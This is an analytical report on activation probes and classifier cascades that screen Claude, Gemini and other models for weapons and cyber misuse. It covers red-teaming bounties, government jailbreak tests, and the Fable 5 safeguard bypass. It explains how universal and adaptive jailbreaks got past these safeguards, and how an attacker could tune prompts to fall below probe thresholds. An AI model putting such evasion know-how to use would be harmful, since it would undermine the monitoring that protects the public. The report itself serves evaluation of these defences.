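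A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a system that refuses requests. A million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false positives, compared with about 500 refusals from the probe cascade. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment only flags conversations for review. Anthropic still relies on its other safeguards to block harmful requests in real time. The priority scores help reviewers decide which flags to look at first.

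Self-assessment has been running since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to Prothom Alo, in August alone it detected more than 100,000 incidents relating to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. A probe trained to recognise weapons questions would not be expected to flag these incidents.

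The method may also be better at detecting misuse that its developers did not anticipate. According to the newspaper, the researchers ran a test in which they removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve with each new model, because the model having the conversation also assesses it.

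That arrangement could be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer a harmful request is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it, and may distort the assessment too. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

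## Which developers say they use probes, and what they disclose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say they run probes on models available to the public. OpenAI has described a two-stage screening system that resembles Anthropic's, without specifying whether either stage reads activations. A developer can test a probe on stored conversations, run it on real traffic without letting it act, use it to alert staff, or let it stop answers. "Deployed" can describe any of these uses except testing on stored conversations, so each company's exact claim matters.

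### Anthropic's production system

Two versions of Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* use the term "production-grade" for different systems. In the conference abstract, the researchers apply it to a cascade without a probe, in which a small language model does the initial screening, and mention linear probes only at the end, as a technique they "explore". In the longer version of January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues apply it to a system that starts with a probe, and describe the cascade without one as an intermediate step. The abstract presumably comes from an earlier draft, which would mean that probes became central to the design only late in the project.

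It is less clear whether this system was blocking answers for real users. The figures from real traffic come from the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and a shadow deployment does not block any answers. However, the researchers define the flag rate in that test as the share of queries refused, and they write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5".

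The sentence may mean that Anthropic had switched the system on. But the paper uses the same verb for its experiments, such as when an earlier cascade guards Claude Opus 4 against red-teamers. The sentence might only identify the model behind the classifiers, especially as the next sentence says that the probe reads that model's activations. The paper is good evidence of a month-long trial on real traffic, but weaker evidence that the system was blocking live requests.

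### Six cyber probes for Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 launch post for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced six new cybersecurity probes to help it track different forms of misuse. In a post published the same day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues explain that the probes measure the model's activations as it generates a response. Anthropic's safeguards team uses them to detect specific harms at scale.

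The rest of that post shows why the company wanted closer monitoring, because it describes Claude doing work that an attacker could also request. The researchers gave Claude access to open-source software and standard tools, without special instructions, and it found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities that they validated. In one case, it read the change history of GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, and found a security-related change. It then looked for other calls to the same function that still had the flaw.

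Anthropic's own rules did not require these probes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a model's capabilities but has no formal threshold for cyber risk, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. But the model had solved nearly all the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking test, and Anthropic could no longer track progress with its existing tests, so it decided to invest in harder tests and more monitoring. It had already disrupted criminals who used its models for extortion, and an espionage campaign that it believes was state-sponsored.

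At launch, Anthropic described the probes as a way to detect misuse and support enforcement. It said only that it "may institute real-time intervention", and Carlini and colleagues warned that blocking would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported more definitely that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement capabilities to include blocking malicious traffic. Anthropic's own posts show that probes were flagging conversations, but they don't show that the system could stop a response when a probe flagged it.

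Anthropic does not list the six probes or give their error rates in either post. It offers Opus 4.6 through its own services and all the major cloud platforms, but does not say in those posts whether the probes run on all of them.

### Monitoring without blocking on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown vulnerabilities and often turn them into working exploits with little human help. In the model's system card, Anthropic says that it relies on probes to monitor for cyber misuse and on restricting access to vetted partners. The probes cover three categories, and Anthropic also says which of them it plans to block in general-release models with strong cyber capabilities:

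| Category | Example | Harmless use | Plan for general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing computer worms | Very rare | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Some | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | Frequent | No blocking announced |

A flag in any category does not block anything on Mythos Preview itself. The partners use the model to secure their own systems and widely used open-source software, and blocking exploit development would interfere with that work.

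How much a correct detection reveals about a user's intentions depends on the category. A user developing a computer worm is probably doing something wrong, because few people have a harmless reason to develop one. Detecting a search for vulnerabilities reveals little about the user's intentions, even if the probe is just as accurate. To judge intent in those cases, Anthropic needs information about the user, which it gets by vetting the partners.

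### Blocking on later Claude models

Anthropic's later general-release models block some requests. Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's post on those safeguards, flagged biology requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the new cyber safeguards target the same exchanges as Fable 5's, except that all users may now search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given such searches as its example of ordinary dual use on Mythos Preview, a category it had not announced plans to block. It therefore seems to have been stricter with Fable 5 than its April plan required, and then to have relaxed the rule.

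Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber capabilities, so the safeguards will continue to block some harmless requests.

In that summary, Anthropic calls these safeguards "classifiers", a term that covers probes, external classifiers and combinations of the two. Readers can't tell from the word alone whether the Mythos Preview probes had moved from monitoring to blocking.

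### Google's live probes

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" the deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They add in their introduction that these probes target cyberattacks and run in production. They claim live use more clearly than Anthropic does in its statement about Sonnet 4.5, but they describe the system in much less detail.

The word "informed" leaves room for Google's live probes to differ from the one in the paper. They might use another design or another version of Gemini, and the statement doesn't specify either. The researchers tested input probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and describe probes on the model's output as an important direction for future work.

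It also leaves out what happens after a flag. In the researchers' description, a score above the threshold triggers an unspecified safeguard, which could be a refusal, a second classifier or a human review. Their cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash was an experiment, and its good results do not show that Google uses the same setup for customers.

The researchers expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse. But their statement about live probes covers only cyberattacks, so it is not evidence that Google also uses probes to screen for weapons-related requests. The statement dates from January 2026, so it doesn't establish which safeguards protect later Gemini models.

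### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their own system with OpenAI's two-stage design. They say a lightweight filter in OpenAI's design identifies content in areas where misuse could do great harm, and only that content goes to a classifier that uses more compute. They quote OpenAI's description of the first tier in its biology system as "a fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content relates to biology.

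Suppose a student asks how manufacturers make vaccines. The question is about biology, so OpenAI's first tier should pass it to a classifier that uses more compute, which then has to label it harmless. Anthropic's probe should ideally give the question a low score, so that it gets no further screening. A request for a lasagne recipe should get no further screening in either system.

Screening by topic may work better against attackers who hide their intentions, because detecting a subject is probably easier than judging intent. A question about a dangerous virus is still about a virus if the attacker presents it as homework or as part of a novel. But the filter could miss an attack that also disguises the subject, for instance with code words.

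The disadvantage is that every harmless biology question gets the more compute-intensive check. This may be practical for biology if it makes up a small share of traffic. It would be harder for cybersecurity, because a filter broad enough to catch disguised attacks might also send a lot of ordinary programming to that check. A probe that detects harmful requests rather than a subject is more useful there, provided it can tell attackers from programmers.

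OpenAI's phrase "classifier model" could mean either a small language model that reads text or a probe that reads activations. The description dates from 2025, so OpenAI may use different safeguards for its newer models. Tillman and Mossing's 2025 research on activation monitoring used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't normally access. This suggests that OpenAI has been able to test probes, but it isn't evidence that the company uses them to screen customers' conversations.

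### Other developers

xAI says in the introduction to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it reduces risks by evaluating its models' behaviour and implementing safeguards. This statement is too general to show whether the safeguards include probes or consist only of text filters or refusal training.

A lack of public statements about probes from xAI, Meta, Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would not show that they don't use them. A company may prefer not to tell attackers which safeguards it uses. Users can't find out by testing the model either, because a refusal looks much the same whether it comes from the model's training, an external classifier or a probe.

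The table summarises the statements that describe a particular system:

| Developer | Model | Domain | Role of the probe | What a flag triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN | Screens all exchanges and contributes to the final score | A second classifier; the shadow deployment only recorded the result | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber | Detects misuse as the model responds | Enforcement work; real-time blocking was only a possibility at launch | Carlini and colleagues |
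| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Monitors three categories of use | No blocking | Anthropic |
| Google | Public versions of Gemini | Cyber | Detects misuse | Not specified in the announcement | Kramár and colleagues |
| OpenAI | System described in 2025 | Biology | No probe confirmed; a topic classifier screens first | A more expensive classifier | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues |

### What outsiders cannot learn

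Even Anthropic's disclosures are scattered across research papers, launch posts, system cards and the Risk Reports that it expects to publish every three to six months.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues publish the weights that combine the two scores in their production system, but not the score thresholds above which the system escalates or blocks an exchange. Another researcher could therefore build a similar system but could not reproduce its decisions.

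Developers have reason to keep details of their probes secret, because an attacker who could estimate a probe's scores and knew its threshold could keep rewriting a prompt until it scored just below that threshold.

There is less reason to withhold escalation rates for each domain. Anthropic's 5.5% is an average over all traffic, and very different systems could produce it. If 2% of conversations concern biology or chemistry, the average would be 5.5% whether the probe escalated all of those conversations and about 3.6% of the rest, or a fifth of them and about 5.2% of the rest.

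In the first case, the probe would act as a topic filter for biology and chemistry, much like OpenAI's first tier. In the second, it would clear most harmless science by itself. Rates for each domain would show how different Anthropic's design is from OpenAI's in practice. Biologists and security researchers could also see how often the system singles out their work, while attackers would learn little they could use.

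Outsiders who see only the overall result also can't tell which stage stopped an attack or let it through, or judge how much the probe contributes. The cascade in the earlier example, with rates of 98% for the probe and 95% for the second stage, stops about 93% of harmful exchanges, but so does one with rates of 94% and 99%. The first system would improve most with a better second classifier, and the second with a retrained probe or a lower probe threshold.

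Developers also do not disclose how often they retrain their probes. Besides training a probe for each new model, a developer can update an existing model's probe when a new jailbreak appears. Anthropic's comparison with Fable 5 "at launch" suggests that the company adjusts safeguards between releases, but does not show how often or whether the changes involve probes. The frequency matters to outside testers because a published test may describe a safeguard that no longer exists if the developer retrains every week. A probe that stays the same for months gives attackers time to find and share its weaknesses.

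### Why the developer has to run the model

A probe can protect a model only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. Anthropic and Google run Claude and Gemini on servers they control or through cloud partners, so users cannot switch the probes off.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer could publish a probe as well, but the model produces the same answers without it, so an attacker can leave the probe out and doesn't need a jailbreak to get past it.

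Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. Because these safeguards are separate from the weights, someone who stole the weights would have the model without them. Refusal training changes the weights, so a stolen copy would keep it, although the thief could try to train it away.

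A company that hosts an open model for others can still use probes to screen its customers. Researchers can train misuse probes on Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, as He and colleagues showed, and a hosting company could do the same. But a customer it refuses can download the model and run it elsewhere. Google can require a probe on Gemini but not on a copy of Gemma that runs on someone else's computer.

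## How the systems have held up in red-teaming

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of its classifiers. The version that starts with a probe had the lowest rate of serious failures, one in about 198,000 queries, though one failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably. A probe that Google tested on cyberattack requests did much worse.

### How the bounty works

The protocol largely follows the one that Sharma and colleagues used for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Participants get eight questions about CBRN weapons and try to find a single strategy that makes a guarded model answer all eight in detail. The reward rises with the number of questions answered, and the maximum is $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

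Cunningham, Wei and colleagues graded the answers by first putting each question to a model without safeguards. A language model used the response to write a rubric listing the key information, and further model calls checked each participant's answer against it. An answer passed if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

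Some campaigns were much larger than others, so the main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The researchers count a participant's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them. This excludes people who just wanted free access to Claude, though it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to rarely trigger the classifiers.

### Results for the four systems

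| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Cascade that starts with a small language model | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
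| Cascade that starts with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The researchers give total red-teaming hours only for the probe-based system. They estimate 1,736 hours from its access logs, less than half of the roughly 3,700 hours spent on the public demonstration of February 2025. At that estimate, testers averaged 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute, so many of the queries were probably small variations or came from scripts.

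Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that the fastest discovery took longer for the probe-based system than for any other. But this system had only one discovery, while the oldest had 13, and the fastest of 13 is likely to be quicker than a single one. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average. The researchers warn that every measure except the rate per thousand queries depends heavily on how much testing a system received.

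Anthropic also says that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak of the new system. This is true if a universal jailbreak has to succeed on all eight questions. The researchers' own looser definition requires only a majority, and the single high-risk vulnerability qualifies because it succeeded on six or seven. It would meet FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75% only if it succeeded on seven.

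### How much the counts can show

Statisticians often model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is $\lambda$ vulnerabilities per thousand queries and red-teamers submit $N$ thousand queries, the chance that they find exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda N}(\lambda N)^k}{k!}$$

A 95% interval contains the rates at which a count as low as the observed one, or as high, would each have at least a 2.5% chance. When the count is one, the expected number $\lambda N$ can be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198 gives the interval for the probe-based system:

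| System | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade that starts with a small language model | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The last interval contains most of the first, so the true rate for the probe-based system could be higher than for the oldest one. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would expect to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, compared with the one they found in the probe-based system. If the two systems were equally robust, the probe-based system would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both about 15% of the time.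 At the rate of the cascade without a probe, red-teamers would expect to find 1.7, so finding one is not surprising.

The campaign was too small to show a lower vulnerability rate than the oldest system's. Even if red-teamers had found no vulnerabilities, the upper end of the interval would have been 0.0186 per thousand queries, almost exactly the oldest system's measured rate. Ten vulnerabilities in 1.98 million queries would have given the same rate as one in 198,000, but with an interval of 0.0024 to 0.0093 per thousand, entirely below the oldest system's interval.

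The evidence for the exchange classifier is somewhat better. All three newer systems use one, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system's separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen about 4.5% of the time. This suggests that judging the question and answer together helped, but it doesn't show whether the probe helped.

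These figures understate the uncertainty because queries are not independent. One participant may submit thousands of variations on a single idea, so there are far fewer separate ideas than queries.

### A clean bounty result that did not hold

The absence of attacks that pass on all eight questions is also weak evidence for the probe-based system. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the oldest system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

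The same result is stronger evidence of robustness for the cascade without a probe. At the oldest system's rate, its 569,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.3 attacks that pass on all eight, with only a 4% chance of producing none. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore missed weaknesses that specialists could find, even though this cascade received almost three times as many queries as the probe-based system later did.

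The researchers report no such jailbreak for the probe-based system. They also do not say whether the same experts attacked it.

### Differences between the campaigns

Anthropic changed the rules between the second and third campaigns. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It stopped deducting queries from participants' credits and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for those that worked on fewer questions, with a 5% bonus for each additional answer that contained at least 75% of the detail in the unguarded model's answer.

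These changes could have raised or lowered the measured rate. Practice questions should help people find vulnerabilities with fewer queries, while free queries make it easier to submit large batches of poor attempts. Lower rewards for partial success might also discourage people from finishing an attack that works on only six questions, even though it would still count as high-risk. The fairest comparisons are therefore between the first two systems and between the last two, since each pair had nearly the same rules.

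The systems also guard different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not expect this to matter much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is less convincing for the last system, because its probe reads the activations of the model it guards, and the same design might do better or worse on another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also refuse more attacks by itself than Opus 4 did, and a successful attack has to get past the model's refusals as well as the classifiers.

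Stricter settings may also have contributed to the probe-based system's better result. The system refused slightly more production traffic than the cascade without a probe, and a stricter system should stop more attacks even if its classifiers are no better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

During development and red-teaming, the researchers found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't stop an attack if a software error keeps it from working, so the researchers recommend testing the whole system as users will encounter it.

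### Tests by governments and outside researchers

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had much more access than bounty participants had. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them unfinished safeguards, models without safeguards, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

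With this access, the government teams found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says it patched some of the weaknesses they reported, and that one jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. It published this account in September 2025, three months before the trial of the probe-based system on real traffic, so the results apply to earlier versions.

Most of the public detail comes from the companies whose products were tested. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts for specifics. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise welcomes the two companies' accounts.

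In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard in its bug bounty. The attack took months of research to develop, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist people with less skill, time and money. UK AISI does not say whether the version it attacked included a probe.

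UK AISI recommends that developers monitor for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because safeguards that judge each exchange separately are hard to defend against this kind of attack. Anthropic's probe also judges each exchange separately, so a developer that adds such a probe still needs this monitoring.

Safeguards in general have become harder to break. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that UK AISI's testers once found a universal jailbreak within minutes and have since needed longer, but that they could still get past every system they tested.

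CAISI has also tested the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the agency's researchers examined an older and a newer version and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank FAR.AI, along with the two government bodies, for red-teaming "various versions" of their system, but they give no results. FAR.AI's public comparison of July 2026 included Claude Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. Because the search was unsuccessful, that figure is a lower limit, and a working jailbreak might cost slightly more or vastly more. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and the remaining weaknesses seem to be to these attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable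 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), researchers ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three language models checked each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed disguises almost always failed. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so many of the successes may have been in areas that Anthropic's weapons and cyber classifiers do not cover.

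### Google's results on rewritten cyber requests

Google's evidence is less favourable to probes. Kramár and colleagues included 431 cyberattack requests that a language model had rewritten to evade detection. Their selected probe missed 183 of them (42.46%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89 (20.65%). The sampling error is about five percentage points for the probe and four for Flash, so chance in which requests were chosen can't explain the difference, though it could explain the differences between Anthropic's systems.

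The miss rate depends heavily on the probe's details. The same rolling attention design missed only 22.97%, close to Flash's figure, when the researchers combined its token scores with MultiMax. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, missed 33.87%.

The threshold matters even more. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks less weight when setting thresholds. The selected design flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks. A developer under pressure to reduce false alarms could lose much of the probe's protection by making the same choice.

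The researchers counted only attacks that remained harmful after rewriting. They had a language model compare Gemini's answer with the one that a version without safety training gave to the original request, and an attack succeeded only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful. An attack also had to get past "the monitor", but they do not specify which classifier this was. If they built the collection by attacking a single classifier, the comparison would be unfair to it.

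Although the collection is called "adaptive red teaming", the attacking model had only one attempt at each request in the final version. An earlier version gave the model feedback and up to ten attempts, but this worked no better than the same number of independent attempts. Human attackers may use feedback better than the model did, so the published miss rates could understate how often a persistent person would evade detection.

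Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their cascade would not necessarily help, because a rewritten attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the second classifier. They report the cascade's overall error but not its error on such attacks.

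Google's 42% miss rate and Anthropic's 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Google counts single requests that one classifier fails to flag, while Anthropic counts strategies that get past a complete system on at least six questions and still produce detailed answers. An attacker with an independent 42% chance of getting past Google's probe on each of eight questions would get past it on six or more about 6% of the time, and would still have to get useful answers from the model.

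Cyber misuse may also be harder to screen for than weapons-related requests, because so many harmless users ask similar questions. OpenAI, like Google, has had trouble with it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI has not confirmed that those safeguards include a probe.

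### Are probes harder to fool?

Anthropic says activation probes are harder to evade than classifiers that read a model's output, because internal representations are harder to manipulate than output. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not test this claim directly, and neither of their two main experiments is a good substitute for a direct test.

One test used stored red-teaming exchanges, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe's decisions. Even so, the probe let through slightly more attacks than the small external text classifier did.

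In the other experiment, the bounty, participants did respond to the system's decisions. But they had to defeat the probe and the external classifier together, and the researchers report no campaign against either one alone. Participants had ordinary access to the model, so they could not see its activations, and a blocked answer presumably did not reveal which score caused the block.

The one high-risk vulnerability could have helped show which part of the system was weaker, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report where the exchanges got through. Either the probe scored them too low to escalate, which would mean the attacker fooled it outright, or it escalated them and the combined score stayed below the final threshold, in which case the external classifier may have been the weaker part.

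In Google's tests, the selected probe missed fewer requests altered with published jailbreaks than Flash did, but about twice as many rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues also cite research by Youstra and others in which probes defended against attacks in cipher better than language models did. One possible explanation is that a cipher changes how a request looks but not the meaning the model extracts from it, while a good rewrite also changes some of the meaning, and therefore the activations. Nobody has tested this explanation on Google's data.

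In research, attackers who could read a model's activations have evaded probes, but customers of a hosted model do not have that access.

In a direct test, the same red-teamers would attack the same model twice, once with only the probe and once with only the external classifier, with both set to refuse the same share of harmless traffic. Each safeguard alone would probably fail more often than the combined system, so the researchers could learn more per thousand queries than they did from the bounty.

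## Claude Fable 5: the safeguard after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a probe-first cascade to stop cyber misuse. Three days later it took the model offline because researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards and the US government had restricted access. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

### What the safeguard had to hold back

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports how often models turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards flag, succeeded in 8.8%. An attacker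 who got past the safeguards completely would gain roughly the difference between those two rates.

The cascade has the same two stages as Anthropic's system for weapons-related requests. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps with tools, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

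When a flag is raised in the web or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic (2026). Developers who connect their own software to the model get a block and a stated reason by default, but they can opt in to the Opus 4.8 fallback.

When nobody was trying to evade it, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. It did so after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 could work on a typical task for a while first. This delay may be unavoidable with tasks that start out looking like ordinary programming. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared.

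### Testing before launch

In its launch post, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that nearly all of this testing was on a different model, Opus 4.8, in a public bounty. Opus 4.8 had the same second classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, trained on the same data. A smaller private bounty used Fable 5 itself.

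| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability |
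| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |

The private bounty found no successful attacks, but with only 2,000 submissions this is weak evidence of robustness. At the public bounty's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. Even if attacks on Fable 5's version succeeded ten times as often, a bounty of this size would find none about two-thirds of the time.

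Bounty participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could go back, which let it split a task into small pieces and retry each one. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with those models' default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5, which is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguard is stronger. However, many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic built the red-teamer itself.

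UK AISI's result is the most worrying in the table. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. An unnamed partner had found that Fable 5 answered none of its harmful single questions, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The results probably differ because UK AISI developed an attack for this system, while the partner used existing ones.

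Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts. UK AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and warned that its times were not a fair way to compare the safeguards with others.

### The bypass and the suspension

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

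At 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal order followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

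The order was an export control that barred access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

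The bypass may not have been the government's only reason. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also mentions concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over who could use Mythos. The length of the suspension therefore doesn't reliably show how serious the bypass was.

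### The dispute over its severity

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, it said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

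Two outside security specialists largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

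Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an administration adviser, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pause access.

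Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with the government. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, which suggests he did not see the problem as specific to Fable 5.

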